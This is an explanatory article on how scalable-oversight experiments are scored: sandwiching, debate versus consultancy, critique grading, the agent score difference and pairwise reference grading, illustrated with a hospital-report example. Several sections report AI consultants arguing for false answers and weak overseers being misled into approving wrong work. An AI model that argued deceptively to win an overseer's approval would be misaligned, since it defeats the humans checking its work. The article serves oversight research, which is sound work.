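# Scoring AI overseers when the outputs they judge are partly right

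## How oversight experiments are scored when the right answer is known

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that may be better than their supervisors at the task. Developers train and check models partly by having people rate their answers. They use the ratings for further training or to decide whether to use an answer. This only works if the raters can tell good work from bad. As models take on work that fewer people can check, researchers run experiments to find procedures that help a weaker judge reach sound judgments about a stronger model.

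In these experiments, an overseer, who may be a person, a model or a team, gives a verdict on an AI output: right or wrong, a score, or a preference for one output over another. An oversight protocol is the help the overseer gets, such as a written critique or a chat with an assistant. The experimenter then compares the verdict with a reference that stands for the truth. If the question has a fixed answer, a few lines of code can make the comparison. If the output is a report, a program or a research plan, it is usually partly right, and the correct verdict is much less obvious.

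### Sandwiching, and the labels that replaced the experts

An experiment on overseeing superhuman AI is hard to score because no one can do the task better than the model, so no one can say whether the overseer judged it correctly. In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this, known as sandwiching. The experimenter picks a task on which a model already beats ordinary people but falls short of specialists. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without the specialists' help, and the specialists judge how well they did only at the end. Cotra gave the example of people without medical training trying to get a language model to give only sound medical advice, without consulting a clinician or a textbook.

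Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran an early version of this in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They dropped the experts and used multiple-choice questions with published answers, a simplification that later work kept. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions from school to professional level, and QuALITY, which asks about stories of some 5,000 words. On QuALITY, participants had a five-minute limit, too short to read the whole story. On MMLU, people alone got 57.2 percent right, the model at its best got 65.6 percent, and people chatting with the model got 75.4 percent. On QuALITY, the figures were 48.6, 66.9 and 76.8 percent. Published estimates put experts at 90 percent or above on both.

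Most later experiments have compared two other protocols, debate and consultancy. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and the overseer decides between them. In consultancy, one AI system argues for one answer and the overseer may question it before deciding.

### What a fixed label gives the experimenter

When every question has a labeled correct answer, scoring requires no judgment. The overseer gets 1 for a verdict that matches the label and 0 for any other, and the average over n questions is the accuracy, p. Random guessing scores 50 percent on average with two options and 25 percent with four. The sampling variance of the accuracy is p(1 − p)/n, so readers can calculate how precise a result is. The same measure applies to a debate, a consultancy and an overseer working alone.

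Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, applied these methods to nine question sets. They converted the questions to two-option form, sampled 128 from each set, and used weaker language models as overseers. At 75 percent accuracy, 128 questions give a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 128), or 3.8 percentage points, and a 95 percent interval of about 7.5 points either way. For the difference between two protocols, each with its own 128 questions, the margin grows to 10.6 points. A five-point advantage on one question set would fall within that margin, so it helps to pool sets of the same type, as Kenton and colleagues did. The formula also assumes that verdicts are independent. Most of their experiments asked each question twice with the options swapped, so they averaged each pair before computing intervals.

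They found that debate beat consultancy on every type of task. Debate was better than no help for all but the weakest overseer when the debaters could quote from an article that the overseer could not see. In other cases, it gave a small benefit or none.

Results with human overseers have since been more favorable to debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while consultancy left it about the same (51.3 before, 48.8 after). With models as overseers, the effect of debate ranged from clear gains to losses. The debate percentages correspond to 38 and then 53 right answers from 92 people, and the simple variance formula gives a 95 percent interval of roughly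 47 to 68 percent for the final figure. The improvement is statistically significant because the same people answered before and after, but the interval for their final accuracy includes the 50 percent expected from a coin flip.

### When agreeing with the model looks like skill

Chance accuracy is often the wrong baseline. In the usual form of consultancy, the experimenter assigns the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so an overseer who always agrees scores exactly 50 percent. In practice, models mostly argue for the answer they would choose. When Kenton and colleagues looked only at cases where the consultant did so, its answer was right 71 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the type of task. An overseer who always agreed with the consultant in those cases would have had the same accuracy.

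In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report two studies of this problem, and the protocols they tried gave no overall gain in either. In one study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban, with help from a model that had answered exactly three of the four correctly. After chatting with the model, they were right 71 percent of the time, compared with the 75 percent they would have got by copying its answers. Half of them had read the model's arguments for both options before the chat. This did not improve overall accuracy, though an exploratory analysis found that these people did better on the questions the model had got wrong.

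In the other study, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of web research per question. Those who also received AI-written research guidelines scored 73 percent, and those who didn't scored 74 percent. Ten people who worked without any AI help scored 73 percent. Both main groups became more confident in the model's answer after their research, even when it was wrong.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed the 2022 data. On MMLU, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. If participants simply answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest, that would explain much of the original gain. This strategy beats both the person and the model alone without anyone evaluating the model's answers, so accuracy can't distinguish it from oversight. Its advantage shrinks as models' knowledge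 covers more of what people know.

### A binary experiment in full

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, dealt with part of this problem by changing the number they report. In their version of debate, one strong model writes a solution and argues for it, a second copy, the critic, says whether it agrees, and a weaker model reads the exchange and judges whether the solution is correct. The consultancy baseline is the same but without the critic. No model has to defend a position it would not have chosen. The tasks were 976 competitive-programming problems, where a solution counts as correct if it passes hidden tests, and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, where the output grid must match the target exactly.

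They avoid plain accuracy because it rewards an overseer who leans towards one verdict, and consultancy pushes overseers towards agreement. They report macro-F1 instead. For each class of answer, right and wrong, F1 is

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

and macro-F1 is the plain average of the two, so the rarer class counts as much as the commoner one.

One of the paper's model pairings, in which the weaker Gemini 3 Flash oversaw Gemini 3.1 Pro, shows the difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 75 of the 120 puzzles and got 45 wrong. The paper's error rates give the counts below, and the left-hand column adds an imaginary overseer who approves everything.

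| | Approves everything | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers approved (of 75) | 75 | 74 | 75 |
| Wrong answers rejected (of 45) | 0 | 23 | 35 |
| Accuracy | 62.5% | 80.8% | 91.7% |
| F1 on right answers | 0.769 | 0.865 | 0.938 |
| F1 on wrong answers | 0 | 0.667 | 0.875 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.385 | 0.766 | 0.906 |

Macro-F1 is used because it gives a poor score to the overseer who approves everything, whose accuracy looks respectable. Nearly all of the gain from debate comes from the overseer approving fewer wrong answers.

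Debate helped in three of the five model pairings and had no effect in the other two. The table gives the change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate, in points, with its 95 percent interval, and the share of all verdicts that approved a wrong answer.

| Task | Debater | Overseer | Change in macro-F1 | Wrong approvals, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 16.0% → 8.7% |
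| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 18.3% → 8.3% |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 27.7% → 18.5% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 13.5% → 13.5% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 13.3% → 14.9% |

In the three pairings that gained, false positives fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points as a share of all verdicts. The fall is much steeper as a share of wrong answers alone. In the Gemini pairing, the overseer went from approving 22 of 45 wrong answers to approving 10 of 45. Elasky and colleagues care most about this kind of error because approving a bad answer during training teaches a model that flawed reasoning earns reward, whereas rejecting a good one only withholds a reward.

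Elasky and colleagues explain the split by two conditions. The critic has to be better than the unaided overseer at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the overseer has to check what the critic says. Neither condition held where debate failed. Among the correct verdicts they reviewed, the gpt-oss overseer had done its own checking in 67 to 82 percent without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one. It seems to have summarized the critic's objection instead of checking it. Because they tested only five pairings, they call this explanation a hypothesis that fits their data.

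The size of the gain is also less robust than the table suggests. With a simpler prompt for the overseer, the first pairing gained 7.3 points instead of 14.0. With a stronger overseer and the original prompt, it gained 3.3. In both cases the gain shrank because the consultancy scores rose, while the debate scores hardly changed. A single number makes protocols easy to compare, but the comparison is specific to the overseer and prompt used.

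### Where labels run out

Even on code, the label can be wrong. Elasky and colleagues had earlier run debates on BigCodeBench, a popular set of 1,140 programming tasks, and found that overseers approved far more "wrong" solutions with debate than without it. Much of the fault lay with the tasks, and a review flagged problems in 646 of them. One task asked for a series of dates including both endpoints, so 1 to 10 January should give ten dates, but its test checked for nine. Both debaters wrote sensible programs and the overseer approved, but the approval was scored as a mistake.

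The researchers had the reverse problem with mathematics. In one pilot debate the final number was correct, but the critic had accepted without checking the step that the whole argument depended on. Scoring by the final number would count that debate as a success. They kept to code contests and logic puzzles because a correct label there means that the answer does what the task asked. They eventually want help with research ideas, experimental design and long plans, but they say their results don't establish that debate helps with these.

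The same caution applies to the other experiments. Bowman and colleagues list their reliance on "unambiguous multiple-choice questions" among the limits of their study, and Recchia and colleagues give the restriction to binary questions as one reason not to read too much into their null result. Negative results may not generalize either, since a protocol that fails on two-option questions might still help someone find the weak paragraph in a report.

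*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) follows the alignment researcher Jan Leike in distinguishing crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear evaluation criteria, so one can verify success and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether an output is good. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy. Most people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though few could write down the rule they use. The troublesome cases are those where human judgment makes systematic errors, which the paper calls hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks.

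Important work tends to be fuzzy even when it looks crisp. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of automated red teaming, in which one AI system searches for bad behaviour in another. Someone has to choose which behaviours to look for, build the test environment, interpret what the model did in it, and decide how to present the results. Each choice can be better or worse, and a mistake may ruin the conclusion or barely affect it. A single label of "correct" or "incorrect" can't record these differences. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, a 2026 paper on debate protocols, makes the related point that an automatic training reward that captures everything relevant gets harder to devise as tasks grow broader.

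A data analysis is a good case to work with. Suppose a hospital asks an AI system whether it can predict which patients will return within a month of going home. The system writes a program, fits a predictive model and delivers a ten-page report. The report has six defects:

- One is critical. Some of the patient records meant for testing the predictive model leaked into the data used to train it, so the accuracy in the headline is far too high.
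- Two are major. The program drops every patient with an incomplete record without asking whether those patients differ from the rest, and the report describes a correlation as a cause.
- Three are minor: a mislabelled axis, a figure in the text that disagrees with a table, and a data source with no citation.

The rest of the report is sound. It addresses the right question, the code runs, and most of the charts are clear and accurate. Experts who review the report rate it 2 out of 5, where 5 is best.

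Two overseers read the same report, which the experts rated 2. Overseer A gives it a 4 and overseer B gives it a 2. Scoring by exact agreement with the experts would give B one point and A none, but it would also give none to an overseer who said 3, which is closer than A's rating. B would get full credit even if B never noticed the leak and simply disliked the charts, and only checking B's critique against the list of defects could reveal that. A pass mark would bring back right-or-wrong scoring, but whether A made a mistake would then depend on where the mark was set.

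## Choosing what to grade: the overseer's verdict, the critique or the finished work

In the hospital example, each overseer gave the report a single number, and the experimenter compared it with the experts' 2 out of 5. The experimenter could instead have graded each overseer's list of the report's problems, or the report after the overseer had worked with the AI system to fix them. Because developers train AI systems on scores like the overseers', the experimenter could also have checked whether they would have given a higher score to a report without the leak.

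Grading the overseer's verdict tests whether the overseer can tell good work from bad, and grading the critique tests whether it can say what is wrong with the work. Grading the finished work that a person and an AI produce together tests whether the team does better work. Grading the reward, the score that the AI would receive under the protocol, tests whether being honest would raise that score. A protocol can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

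### When the AI does most of the work

Grading the finished work measures what the hospital will use, but the quality of that work depends on who wrote it as well as on who checked it. In an invented example, experts mark such reports out of 100. An analyst working alone scores 45, the AI system alone scores 70, and the two together score 72. The collaboration scores 27 points more than the analyst alone, but the analyst would have gained 25 of those points by handing in the AI's report unread.

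Experimenters often omit the model-alone arm that would reveal this. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis of human-AI collaboration, covers 1,955 comparisons between human-AI teams and people working alone, in which the teams did better by 0.53 standard deviations on average. Only 171 of the results included a test of the AI alone, and in those the teams did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two partners working alone.

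The shortfall depends on whether the human or the AI is the stronger partner. An earlier review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, as reported in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), found that teams beat the stronger partner by 0.46 when it was the human and trailed it by 0.54 when it was the AI. Scalable oversight mostly concerns cases where the AI is stronger. The pattern doesn't always hold, though. Recchia and colleagues point out that the same review found losses in decision tasks but gains in content creation, and no overall effect either way in the studies from 2022 and 2023.

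Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, graded the finished work and included the model alone as a comparison. The task in each of their 37 test cases was to write a requirements document for a website. For each case they took a real website, had a model write a detailed specification of it, and treated that as what the user wanted. The user began with a one-line request, such as wanting a recipe-sharing site. The protocol then split the job into a tree of small decisions. At each one the user picked or ranked options, or answered "don't care" or "don't know", and the system used the answers to revise the remaining questions.

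To score a document, they broke the user's intent into separate requirements and computed

alignment score = requirements that the document satisfies / all requirements

| Model writing the document | Model alone | Ordinary chat with the user | Guided questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

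The paper's headline improvement of 54 percent compares guided questions with ordinary chat on Gemini. But ordinary chat had made Gemini's document worse than the one it wrote from the opening request alone. Compared with documents written from that request alone, the improvement is 19 percent for Gemini and under 4 percent for Claude. The averages also depend on how one pools the requirements. A plain mean of the five parts of the document cuts Gemini's gain over chat from 54 to 31 percent, and GPT-5's from 33 to 18 percent.

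In these runs, the model DeepSeek R1 played a non-expert user, though it had the full specification. Claude and GPT-5 couldn't play this role consistently because they would not say that they didn't know or didn't care. Zhou and colleagues also tried the protocol with one real non-expert on ten cases, and the score again rose as the person answered more questions. Another model graded the documents. It agreed with one other model about 87 percent of the time and with a second about 90 percent, but agreement can't reveal a mistake that all three make.

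The study gives fair evidence that structured questions get more of a user's wishes into a document. It did not test whether users could recognize a bad document, because they answered questions about their preferences and never had to judge the result. Overseer A might answer every question about the hospital's needs sensibly and still miss the leak.

### Testing the person without the AI

A model-alone arm shows how much the analyst added, but not how. The analyst might have caught an error in the AI's work or written a good paragraph. Telling these apart requires a task where the analyst only evaluates, without AI help.

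Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, ran both kinds of task with the same people. They recruited 20 professionals at a large technology company, five each from data science, design, product management and software engineering. Each had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, using a coding agent that ran Claude Sonnet 4.6.

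The brief stated that the dataset had no record of who had left, so participants had to construct a stand-in. Working alone, the agent built one from columns in the data and then trained a model to predict it from the same columns. The resulting accuracy of above 90 percent is meaningless because the procedure is circular.

Two researchers each graded half of the notebooks, starting from a model's draft scores. They corrected 15 of the 160 scores. They graded completeness separately from validity. Completeness meant that the notebook contained the four things the brief asked for, and validity meant that it handled the missing record properly, avoided circularity and tested the model soundly. The researchers also questioned participants about what they had built.

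| | Eight more expert participants | Twelve less expert participants |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 14.6 points lower | 14.6 points higher |
| Validity | 59% | 50% |
| Understanding of their own notebook | 51% | 22% |

Two designers scored 100 percent for completeness on the notebooks they handed in but could not answer any of the questions about them. Of the 15 notebooks with a trained model, 11 had the circularity problem, and none of the people who wrote them had noticed. If an experimenter had graded only completeness, the people who checked least would have ranked near the top.

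Participants then spent another 30 minutes working without AI on a different analysis of the same dataset. They edited a flawed plan and wrote a critique of a flawed notebook. Ma and colleagues had planted eight defects, five in both documents and three in the notebook only. The table shows how many of the 20 participants raised each defect.

| Planted defect | In the plan | In the notebook | In either |
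|---|---|---|---|
| Drops people who never used the product, in a study of who uses it | 12 | 5 | 14 |
| Measures use by a single number | 9 | 8 | 12 |
| Compares departments but not levels of seniority | 10 | 9 | 12 |
| Treats a correlation above 0.3 as a conclusion | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Presents correlations to stakeholders as a bar chart | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Chart scale exaggerates correlations close to zero | – | 3 | 3 |
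| Code does not do what the text claims | – | 0 | 0 |
| Text never states that the result was close to zero | – | 0 | 0 |

In the notebook, participants made 31 of 160 possible catches, or 19 percent. They did best on defects visible from reading the text. Nobody caught the two that required comparing the text with the code or the numbers. The same kind of comparison would reveal the circular model in the main task.

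Of the studies here, this one separates evaluation from production most cleanly, but it's small. All 20 people worked for one company, and one researcher decided what counted as a catch. Some participants may also have complained about the plan and not bothered to repeat the complaint for the notebook. Ma and colleagues say they can't validate the AI-free tasks as a proxy for how people oversee an agent, partly because the main task left so little time for checking. A person who misses a defect when working alone might find it by asking the agent the right question.

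### Verdicts on work that is already finished

Another way to keep production out of the score is to give the overseer finished outputs. For example, in *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) took 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models and collected fact-checking verdicts from paid online raters and from an AI fact-checker that could search the web.

Raters chose from five labels: accurate, inaccurate, unsupported, disputed, or not in need of a source. For scoring, the researchers counted everything except "accurate" as inaccurate and compared the result with labels from high-quality raters. This makes the experiment an ordinary right-or-wrong one but loses some information, since a rater who called a plainly false sentence "unsupported" got full credit.

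| Who gave the verdict | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of several people | 80.6% |
| AI fact-checker | 87.7% |
| AI, with people deciding where it was unsure | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

The AI rated each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of ratings that agreed with the most common one. People took over when this was 0.62 or lower, which happened for 280 sentences. On those, the AI was right 60.5 percent of the time, and the majority vote of unaided people was right 71.3 percent of the time. Showing people the search results and quotations the AI found raised their majority vote to 84.5 percent. The whole gain over the AI comes from these sentences. Bringing people in added about 30 correct verdicts, and giving them the evidence added another 37. The researchers picked the 0.62 cutoff because it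 was among the best on these same sentences, which slightly inflates the result, though a range of other cutoffs also beat the AI alone.

Testing an AI alone matters here too, because an AI can do the judging as well as the writing. The best protocol scores 16 points higher than one unaided person and 3.6 points higher than the AI fact-checker. Jain and colleagues note that CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to criticize code, beat individual people, but human-AI teams using it did not beat CriticGPT alone.

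The researchers also split the 280 sentences by whether the AI's own rating was right. Where it was right, seeing the evidence alone raised individual accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 percent. Where it was wrong, accuracy was 64.0 percent with the evidence and 61.5 percent without, a difference that could be chance. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and rating, they reached 86 percent where the AI was right but did significantly worse than unaided people where it was wrong, so there was no reliable overall gain. In a later round, with more practiced raters, even the evidence no longer helped. A verdict score therefore applies only to the overseers tested, at their level of practice.

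Relying instead on overseers' accounts of how carefully they checked, or on logs of what they did, is risky. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that failed visibly, and sometimes code with a defect that the available tests did not catch. People readily spotted the visible failures, but they often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident, and many had run checks that could not have revealed the problem. Similarly, participants in Ma and colleagues' study who trusted AI more were more confident in their notebooks, but the graders did not score those notebooks any higher.

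### Scoring a critique by the correction it produces

Overseer B could match the experts' grade of 2 just because it disliked the charts. To find out how often right verdicts rest on bad reasons, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RealCritic*, re-examined an earlier benchmark that had counted a critique as good whenever its verdict was right. They had a model critique solutions to math problems and asked graduate students in science and engineering to read the critiques. The model's verdict was right in 81.3 percent of cases. But about a third of those right verdicts (26.0 percent of all cases) came with a poor critique, which blamed the wrong step or found an imaginary error in a solution that the model had rightly called correct.

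One benchmark scores a critique by the correction that follows it. A model reads a problem and a proposed solution, writes a critique, and then writes a corrected solution. It earns a point if the corrected answer is right. About half of the 2,093 proposed solutions were already right, so a model that changed nothing would score about 50 percent.

The six models tested, all from 2024, averaged between 55.1 and 65.6 percent. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, all six scored below 50, meaning they spoiled more right answers than they fixed wrong ones. Counting only the errors found would not have shown this, because that count doesn't penalize damage to good work.

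A model can produce a right answer without using its critique, by solving the problem afresh. Tang and colleagues reviewed 100 critiques by hand and found that 98 followed the required steps. This shows that the models wrote a critique first, but not that the correction depended on it. They also had each model solve the problems from scratch. Only two of the six, o1-mini (65.6 against 59.3 percent) and Mistral Large (61.0 against 58.9), did better when correcting another model's solution. The other four did the same or worse.

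To use this method on the hospital report, an experimenter can separate the critic from the reviser. The overseer lists the problems, and one fixed model revises the report from that list. Experts grade the report before and after. The same model also revises the original report without a list, and the overseer gets credit only for improvement beyond that. If B complained about the charts, the revised report would have better charts but still contain the leak. The drawback is that experts have to grade several versions of each report.

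### Scoring the reward that the AI would earn

As the consultancy results showed, accuracy also rewards an overseer who simply agrees with a mostly honest AI. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, therefore propose to measure how much better the AI does by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. They call this the agent score difference:

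ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability that the overseer gives to the true answer after the AI has argued for it. To get p(false), the experimenter runs the protocol again with the AI arguing for the false answer, and records the probability that the overseer gives to that answer. Because these are separate runs, the two probabilities need not add up to 1. If p(true) is 0.8 and p(false) is 0.6, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. The AI does better by being honest, but when it lies, the overseer still rates the false answer as more likely than not. A negative difference would mean that the AI does better by lying.

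The case for the agent score difference rests on a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the AI picks an answer and the overseer always believes it. Given the choice of which answer to defend on a sample of grade-school math problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right one over 90 percent of the time. The trusting overseer would thus be over 90 percent accurate without checking anything. But this overseer would assign probability 1 to the AI's answer whether the AI was honest or lying, so the agent score difference is log 1 − log 1 = 0.

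In their experiment, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used squared errors in place of logarithms, since the logarithm of zero is infinite. Their formula then simplifies to 2 × (p(true) − p(false)), with a maximum of 2. The overseer was GPT-4o mini, and stronger models argued about 100 math problems.

| Protocol | Agent score difference (maximum 2) |
|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |
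| Overseer hears no argument | 1.24 |
| Overseer reads one argument | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Under consultancy, the overseer believed true answers only 14 to 18 percentage points more than false ones, compared with 62 points when it ignored the AI. Being able to question the consultant seems to have made this overseer easier to mislead. Debate did much better than consultancy, but only slightly better than giving the overseer no help. The researchers call the experiment small and demonstrative. Its models also lied because a prompt told them to, and a model with its own reasons to deceive might argue differently.

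Reports vary in quality rather than being simply true or false. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that quality ratings could replace right and wrong labels, but they give no formula for this. The measure below is inferred from their squared-error version, and they did not test it.

Take a set of tasks with two outputs each, one of which has the higher reference grade. Run the protocol separately on each output, with the AI defending whichever one it has submitted. Then replace p(true) with the overseer's score for the better output and p(false) with the score for the worse one, drop the factor of 2, and average over tasks:

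graded difference = mean score given to the better outputs − mean score given to the worse outputs

Suppose the AI system could also have written a hospital report that had no leak and didn't confuse correlation with cause, and that the experts would rate that report 4.

| | Original report | Better report | Graded difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Overseer A | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Overseer B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
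| Overseer who trusts everything | 5 | 5 | 0 |

A and B tie on exact agreement, since each matches the experts on one report out of two, but the graded difference separates them. The AI gains nothing by fixing the leak under A's scores, while B's scores give it a reason to.

An overseer's general strictness doesn't affect this measure, since marking everything a point lower leaves the difference unchanged. But an overseer who often gives 1s and 5s will show larger differences than a cautious one with the same judgment, so the experts' own difference should be reported alongside the result. The average can also hide pairs in which the overseer scored the worse work higher. If nine pairs show a difference of 1 and the tenth shows −3, the mean is still 0.6, even though the AI would score much higher in the tenth case by submitting the worse work. It therefore makes sense to report the share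 of reversed pairs too, particularly if the scores will be used in training, where a model can learn to seek out such cases.

### Which object answers which question

| Research question | What to grade | What to compare it with | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the overseer tell good work from bad? | Verdicts on finished outputs | The overseer without help; an AI rater alone | Jain and colleagues |
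| Can the overseer say what is wrong? | Critiques, against known defects | The same person's work with the AI | Ma and colleagues, tasks without AI |
| Does the critique lead to better work? | The corrected output | The output left unchanged; a fresh attempt without the critique | Tang and colleagues |
| Does the team produce better work? | The final artifact | The model alone; the human alone | Zhou and colleagues, without a human-alone arm |
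| Does honest or better work pay? | The scores that the AI would earn for better and worse outputs | An overseer who hears no argument; an overseer who trusts everything | Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, for true and false answers |

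## Getting a reference grade: rating outputs one at a time or comparing them in pairs

The experts rated the original hospital report 2 and the better one 4, and we have taken those ratings as given in every score so far. An experimenter can get a reference grade by asking experts to rate each output by itself or to pick the better of two. The choice affects how noisy the reference is, how much it costs and what the experimenter can learn from it about an overseer.

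### Rating one output at a time

A grade of 3 out of 5 means little unless graders agree on what a 3 looks like, so the experimenter describes each level, usually in a rubric, and picks example outputs for it. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, did this with specialists in Chinese painting. Before rating, each expert studied reference paintings for every level from 1 to 5. These were not among the 150 paintings to be graded, and they stayed available in a side panel. The experts then rated one painting at a time, giving it a whole number from 1 to 5 on each of five qualities, such as composition. Ten paintings appeared twice to test consistency. The reference grade is usually the average across experts.

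Some judgments are hard to make by rating outputs one at a time. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well language models represent the past, needed to give answers partial credit based on how likely they were in a historical setting. Experts could not say with confidence whether an answer seen alone was 30, 50 or 70 percent likely, so the researchers checked their partial-credit scores by asking readers to choose between two answers.

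### Comparing two at a time

To compare two outputs, the experimenter removes anything that identifies who or what made them, puts them in random order and shows them to an expert with the original request. The expert picks the better one and ideally gives a reason.

The experimenter also has to decide whether to allow ties. Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026), in *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, made professional designers choose between AI-made images, videos and web pages, while Zhao and colleagues let their experts call a tie. Some of those experts never called a tie, and one did so on about a quarter of pairs. Including ties also changes the measured agreement between people, so a study should report agreement both with and without them. *MindTailor* (2026), a paper on emotional-support chatbots, cites earlier figures that put this agreement at about 63 percent with ties included and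 81 percent without them.

Comparing every output with every other soon takes a lot of work, because n outputs make n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Fifty paintings make 1,225 pairs, and Zhao and colleagues used 612 of them for each type of painting, chosen so that any two paintings were either compared directly or both compared with a third. Without such links, the results can't place one group of outputs relative to another. In a trial with an AI judge, half the pairs gave nearly the same ranking as all of them (a correlation of 0.986). *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) chooses which pairs to compare as the results come in, so the number of comparisons grows in proportion to m log m for m competitors, instead of m².

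### Turning choices into scores

The standard way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. It gives each output a quality score q and assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(q_i − q_j)))

Two outputs with equal scores each win half the time. An output that scores 1 point higher than another wins 73 percent of the time, and one that scores 2 points higher wins 88 percent. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable.

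Suppose the AI system also wrote a third hospital report, the patched report, which fixes the leak but keeps the other defects. Ten experts compare each pair of reports.

| Pair | Observed wins for the first report | Wins under the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| Better against patched | 7 of 10 | 7.0 |
| Patched against original | 8 of 10 | 8.0 |
| Better against original | 9 of 10 | 9.0 |

With the original report set at 0, the fitted scores are 1.38 for the patched report and 2.21 for the better one. A single scale describes these choices well. The first two rows alone imply gaps of ln(7/3) = 0.85 and ln(8/2) = 1.39, which together predict that the better report beats the original 90 percent of the time, matching the observed rate.

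Experts' choices may be less consistent than this. Suppose the better report had won only 4 of its 10 comparisons with the original, with the other two rows unchanged. Most experts would then prefer the better report to the patched one, the patched one to the original, and the original to the better one. The model still produces scores, and it puts the better and patched reports equal, 0.41 above the original. But it now predicts 5 wins for better over patched, 6 for patched over original and 6 for better over original, while the experts gave 7, 8 and 4. An experimenter who looks only at the scores would miss this mismatch, so it's worth comparing predicted wins with observed ones.

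Elo ratings, developed for chess, use the same idea but update after every comparison. The winner gains K × (1 − its predicted chance of winning), and the loser drops by the same amount. If K is 32 and the two start level, the winner gains 16 points. Results then depend somewhat on the order of the comparisons, so Zhao and colleagues went through theirs 150 times with shrinking steps. For ties, they also fitted an extension by Roger Davidson from 1970:

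P(tie) = ν·exp((q_i + q_j)/2) / (exp(q_i) + exp(q_j) + ν·exp((q_i + q_j)/2))

The parameter ν measures how readily graders call ties. At ν = 1, two equally good outputs tie a third of the time, and ties become rarer as the gap in quality grows.

### Scoring the overseer against each kind of reference

If the experts gave ratings, the overseer's score can be the average distance between its grades and theirs. If they compared pairs, the score can be the share of pairs it orders the same way they did, counting a tie as half. Suppose the experts rate the patched report 3, and a third overseer, C, joins A and B.

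| | Original | Patched | Better | Mean distance | Pairs in the experts' order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2 | 3 | 4 | | |
| Overseer A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1.0 | 50% |
| Overseer B | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.3 | 83% |
| Overseer C | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1.0 | 100% |

A's and C's scores are equally far from the experts' scores, but A can't tell the reports apart, while C ranks them perfectly and scores them a point too high. C is the best choice if the hospital wants to pick the best of three reports, but B is safer for deciding whether the original is fit to use.

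### GDPval and the reliability of professionals

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used comparisons to grade AI on professional work. This OpenAI benchmark draws its tasks from 44 occupations, and a task takes a professional seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, people in the same occupation read the request and ranked two or more unlabeled pieces of work, one of them by a human professional. Each model did each task three times, and three people graded each result, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took over an hour on average, so grading one model took at least about 2,000 hours of professional time. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

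To measure agreement, they gave each verdict H a value of 1 if the grader preferred the AI's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two graders is the average of

1 − |H₁ − H₂|

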